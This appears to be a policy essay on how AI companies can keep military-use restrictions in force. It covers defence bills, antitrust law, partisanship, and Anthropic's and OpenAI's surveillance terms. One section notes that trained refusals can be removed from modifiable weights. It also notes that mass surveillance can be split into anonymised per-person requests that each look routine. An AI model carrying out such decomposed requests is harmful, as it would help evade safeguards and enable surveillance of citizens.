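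The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 to 206, with six Democrats in favour and seven Republicans against, according to MeriTalk. The bill would give the Department a year to update the directive and would require a programme for reporting AI failures. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the House draft did not strengthen human control of autonomous weapons. The measure was still stalled in the Senate in July, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Ioanes's *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (2026) reported that senators were still arguing over the bill on 12 November, including a provision on weapons technology shared with Israel. Negotiators from both chambers normally agree a compromise for votes in December or January, and they could still cut the bans.

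An early sign of failure would be a compromise text that restores a waiver or replaces a ban with a duty to report. A later sign would be having too few people to check compliance. The Pentagon office that would test whether covered weapons work as intended faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### Protecting the company or banning the use

Congress also considered protecting suppliers that refuse. In March, Democratic Representative Sam Liccardo proposed barring agencies from blacklisting a company for declining to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens. The House Financial Services Committee rejected his amendment 25 to 16 along party lines, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

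Liccardo defended the amendment by describing Anthropic's dispute with the Department. Warren Davidson, a Republican, called the amendment "out of place" in the Defense Production Act, which usually has support from both parties. The committee's Republican chairman, French Hill, said defence purchases always involve uses someone may object to, and that this doesn't make the government's response retaliation.

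Three months later, Senate Republicans accepted limits on the uses themselves. The label seems to have stuck to Anthropic more than to the idea of limiting military AI. The comparison is rough, because the two committees are in different chambers and the Senate text was one part of a large bill. Liccardo's amendment would also have weakened the government's bargaining position with many suppliers, so a Republican might have opposed it without any hostility to Anthropic.

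Some people on the right objected to how the Department treated the company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* reproduces a letter in which signatories from different parties called the threatened designation "a profound departure from its intended purpose". NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry* reports similar unease in the industry. But *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill from October that would give large AI contractors new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance, neither of which would protect a supplier's terms.

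A developer that wants its restriction to become law should probably campaign for a bill that bans the restricted use without mentioning the developer. Such a ban would protect the public even if the developer never got its contract back.

### Agreement among companies

Competitors can undercut a restriction only if they are willing to supply the forbidden use. In the earlier model of the Department's choice, the Department would gain 45 by leaving the unlabelled supplier and 65 by leaving the labelled one. If three rivals are ready to take over, it loses 40 by leaving, so it leaves either supplier. If one of the three adopts the same restriction, the loss rises to 50, so the Department stays with the unlabelled supplier but still leaves the labelled one. If two adopt it, the loss is 80 and the Department stays with either. With these assumed numbers, a party label doubles the number of competitors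 that must adopt the restriction to keep the Department from leaving, from one to two.

A joint refusal by AI companies is fragile because the one company that accepts the terms may win the whole contract. xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" before the Department excluded Anthropic, so Google and OpenAI would both have had to refuse. Warning signs include a rival announcing a deal without publishing the terms, and wording that changes from "shall not" to "should not", as it reportedly did in Google's contract.

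Antitrust law makes such agreements risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

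The suit is not about usage restrictions, and similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement. But a promise among four developers not to sell the Pentagon a surveillance tool would look much more like an illegal boycott. Even a weak case can end cooperation, since the advertisers' alliance GARM closed before any court had ruled on the claims against it.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July to protect some cooperation between AI companies. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) lists model theft by foreign adversaries, cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control over advanced systems among the threats covered. The bill's supporters range from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. But it excludes boycotts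 and other anticompetitive conduct unrelated to security threats, so a joint refusal to serve the US government would probably get no protection.

Senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI to the defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

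Companies have safer ways to get the same result. Each can adopt a restriction independently and publish the wording, so that others can copy it without promising anything. They can also lobby Congress together for a ban, because American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government from antitrust claims.

### What a supplier can enforce on a customer's systems

A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can block requests or suspend an account, as Microsoft did with the Israeli defence ministry. If the model runs on the customer's network, the supplier has to rely mostly on refusals trained into the model. A customer that receives the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in a form it can change may be able to train those refusals away.

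Surveillance is especially hard to prevent through training because it can be split into requests that each look like routine data analysis. A model can easily recognise a request to profile a named citizen. But an agency could replace the names in a million people's location records with numbers, then send the model a separate request for each person, such as one for a two-line summary of where "person 48,213" spends time. The agency could put the names back afterwards. Only someone who sees the requests together can tell that they amount to mass surveillance.

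The contract could let someone other than the supplier see how the military uses the system. The Senate's defence bill would require weapons systems to record how they selected targets. A similar record of bulk queries about Americans would let the Department's inspector general or a congressional committee check for abuse. This would answer part of the Department's objection to Anthropic, because no vendor would be watching military operations, but its effectiveness would depend on the inspector general's independence.

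Technical controls also have a political drawback, because those that would work best against a misbehaving agency are the easiest for officials to attack. The Washington appeals court counted built-in restrictions as evidence of risk, and Trump opposed any supplier's power to block a military system in his June memorandum. People outside the contract can look for signs that such controls are weakening, such as a move from the supplier's cloud to the customer's network, a special version for one agency, or a contract term that provides for fewer refusals.

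### Whether to stay out of party politics

Many people who work on AI safety argue for strict nonpartisanship. They accept that asking for regulation is political, but they want advocates to stay quiet about other political issues, because an advocate who also comments on immigration or housing gives some listeners a reason to dismiss the warning about AI. Their main example is climate change, which threatens everyone but still divided American voters by party. They blame that division on industries that worked to present climate change as a left-wing cause, and on activists who also took up many other causes. On this view, Amodei's description of Trump as a "feudal warlord" did nothing to protect Anthropic's restrictions and gave the company's critics something to quote.

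Others reply that any issue will become partisan once it is prominent enough, however careful its advocates are. They recommend passing laws quietly, with sponsors from both parties, before most voters take an interest. The Senate's defence bill fits this advice, since the new limits are a small part of a law that Congress passes every year. But Apple's fight with the FBI was front-page news, and the views of the two parties' voters stayed fairly similar. Prominence probably makes a partisan split more likely, but not certain.

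A third group thinks a public stand is worth its drawbacks, and some of its members would rather have firm allies on the left than weak support from both parties. They could point out that OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms after only two days of public criticism, and that senators introduced the six bills on military AI within about four months of Anthropic's refusal. But the war in Iran was also drawing attention to the subject, so the bills can't be credited to the refusal alone. Relying on one party is also dangerous for a restriction that has to outlast elections.

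A company can combine the first and third views by refusing in public but discussing only the use it refuses. Almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats want a human to decide on lethal force, so a company that keeps to that question starts with support in both parties. Signs that the restriction is becoming partisan would be bills whose sponsors increasingly come from one party, or politicians who defend the restriction mainly by attacking the president.

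### Anthropic's attempts to lose its label

Anthropic tried several times to look less partisan before the break with the Department. In an October 2025 statement, Amodei stressed the company's defence work, praised parts of the administration's AI policy and agreed with remarks by Vice President JD Vance. He also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude less politically biased than most competing models.

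The next month, Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Its researchers gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides and checked whether the answers were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%), and above OpenAI's GPT-5 (89%). Anthropic designed the test and used Claude to grade the answers, but it published the method so that others could repeat the test.

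In February 2026, the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and candidates from both parties. It also appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. Trump called the company "radical left" about two weeks later.

These efforts did not prevent the attack, but they may have helped elsewhere. Republicans and Democrats gave the company almost the same reputation score that spring, and civilian agencies later returned as customers. Nobody can tell how much Liddell or the tests contributed to either.

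The bias tests addressed the charge that Claude gives "woke" answers, but officials were angry about Anthropic's lobbying, staff and military terms. The donation may even have strengthened the label, because spending on elections antagonizes the candidates a company opposes, whichever party they belong to. A public record of the requests Anthropic has refused, with the dates and the rule applied, would address the charge of selective enforcement more directly. If the company had refused similar requests under Biden, the record would show it. Secrecy would limit the detail, and a short list of refusals from only one administration would reinforce the charge.

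The November elections were encouraging for groups like Public First Action, but they are only weak evidence that voters reward support for safety restrictions, and no evidence about Anthropic's two in particular. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's own groups did poorly, but AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group that backed many Democrats would have done well whatever it said about AI. The new Congress is more likely to pass strong AI laws, but Trump can veto them.

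### Choosing the reason to give

A developer can defend the same restriction as a protection of constitutional rights, as a response to unreliable technology, or as a matter of conscience. Amodei used all three in some form.

Constitutional rights appeal to people in both parties, and privacy divides them less than military force does. But a developer that uses constitutional rights to justify a restriction risks also using them to define what it forbids. A defence-bill amendment by Democratic Representative Valerie Foushee, which the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June, lists AI surveillance as a risk where it would "implicate the Fourth Amendment or applicable Federal privacy law". A usage restriction worded like that might not cover location data the government buys, because the government can argue that buying records is not a search. A developer would do better to mention the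 Constitution when explaining the restriction, and to describe the forbidden activity in the restriction's text.

Reliability is a good basis for restricting AI weapons because people can measure it. Just Security reports that in early tests, Project Maven's software correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that the software's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. An argument based on reliability also doesn't require anyone to distrust the president. But it weakens as the technology improves, and a system with a lower error rate can still do more harm if it checks more targets. Suppose human analysts check 100 targets a day and get 5% wrong, while a newer system checks 1,000 and gets 4% wrong. The system would meet the error-rate condition in Slotkin's waiver, yet mistakes would rise from 5 a day to 40.

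An ethical objection still applies when the model improves, and it may matter most to employees. It is also the easiest to attack, because critics can ask why a company's ethical views should bind an elected government. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey suggests that it may also be the least persuasive argument to the public.

Researchers do not seem to have tested these reasons against one another while keeping the restriction's wording the same. Such a test would also have to include a party leader's attack, since the most popular reason before an attack may not be the one that best withstands it.

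### Which anchor answers which pressure

| Anchor | If the buyer wants the use | If a rival offers it | If a party attacks the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Strong where it names the use and allows no waiver | Strong, since it binds the buyer whoever supplies the model | Fairly strong, though the executive branch enforces it |
| Agreement among companies | Works while nearly all of them refuse | Strong until one company leaves | Weak, and it invites lawsuits |
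| Technical design | Strong on the supplier's servers, weaker on the customer's | None | Weak, since officials can call it sabotage |
| Support in both parties | Weak unless it leads to a law | None | Strong |

A company can combine anchors so that one makes up for another's weaknesses. Technical design, for example, doesn't stop a rival from making a competing offer, but it can make a statute easier to enforce by producing records that an inspector can check.

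### Two restrictions assessed

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that the Department may not use their models for mass surveillance of Americans, but the two restrictions are in very different positions.

| Question | Anthropic's ban | OpenAI's contractual version |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove it? | Anthropic alone, for any customer | OpenAI and the Department together |
| Who would gain? | Anthropic, if removal ended its exclusion | The Department, and OpenAI if it feared losing the contract |
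| Who supplies a substitute? | OpenAI, Google and xAI already do | Google and xAI |
| What does the law add? | Some protection for explaining a refusal in public, none for keeping the contract | A duty to keep the contract, which only the two parties can normally enforce |
| What would change the verdict? | A settlement with the Department on new terms | Publication of the signed text, or evidence of how the safeguards work |

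Anthropic's ban will probably remain formally in place for some time. The company has already suffered most of the harm from keeping it, and the Department's contract was worth less than 1% of its revenue. If Anthropic dropped the ban now, it would lose the goodwill it gained by refusing and might still remain excluded. Partisan framing makes the ban harder to drop, because customers and staff who admire the refusal would see any retreat as surrender to Trump. The ban has little effect on the Department, which says it no longer uses Claude, but it still matters for Anthropic's other government customers. Because the company can agree special terms with them, the ban would most likely fail through an unpublished exception for one agency.

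OpenAI's restriction probably prevents more surveillance today than Anthropic's because it applies to a customer that is using the model. It expressly covers bought data, and OpenAI says it can block breaches from its own cloud. But the restriction is also easier to weaken without anyone noticing. The Department could read "intentionally" narrowly, or ask for looser safeguards at the next renewal and mention that Google has already agreed to adjust its own. This could happen without any partisan framing, since a future administration of either party could want the same change and OpenAI would have the same competitors. OpenAI's restriction is therefore less likely than Anthropic's to remain effective for several years.

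The Senate's surveillance ban could change both conclusions. If it becomes law with no waiver and expressly covers purchased data, the Department could not lawfully get the forbidden analysis from any supplier, so it would matter much less whether either company kept its promise. If negotiators remove the ban or leave out purchased data, OpenAI's wording will remain one of the few known limits on that use inside the Department, and competitors will still have a reason to offer weaker limits.
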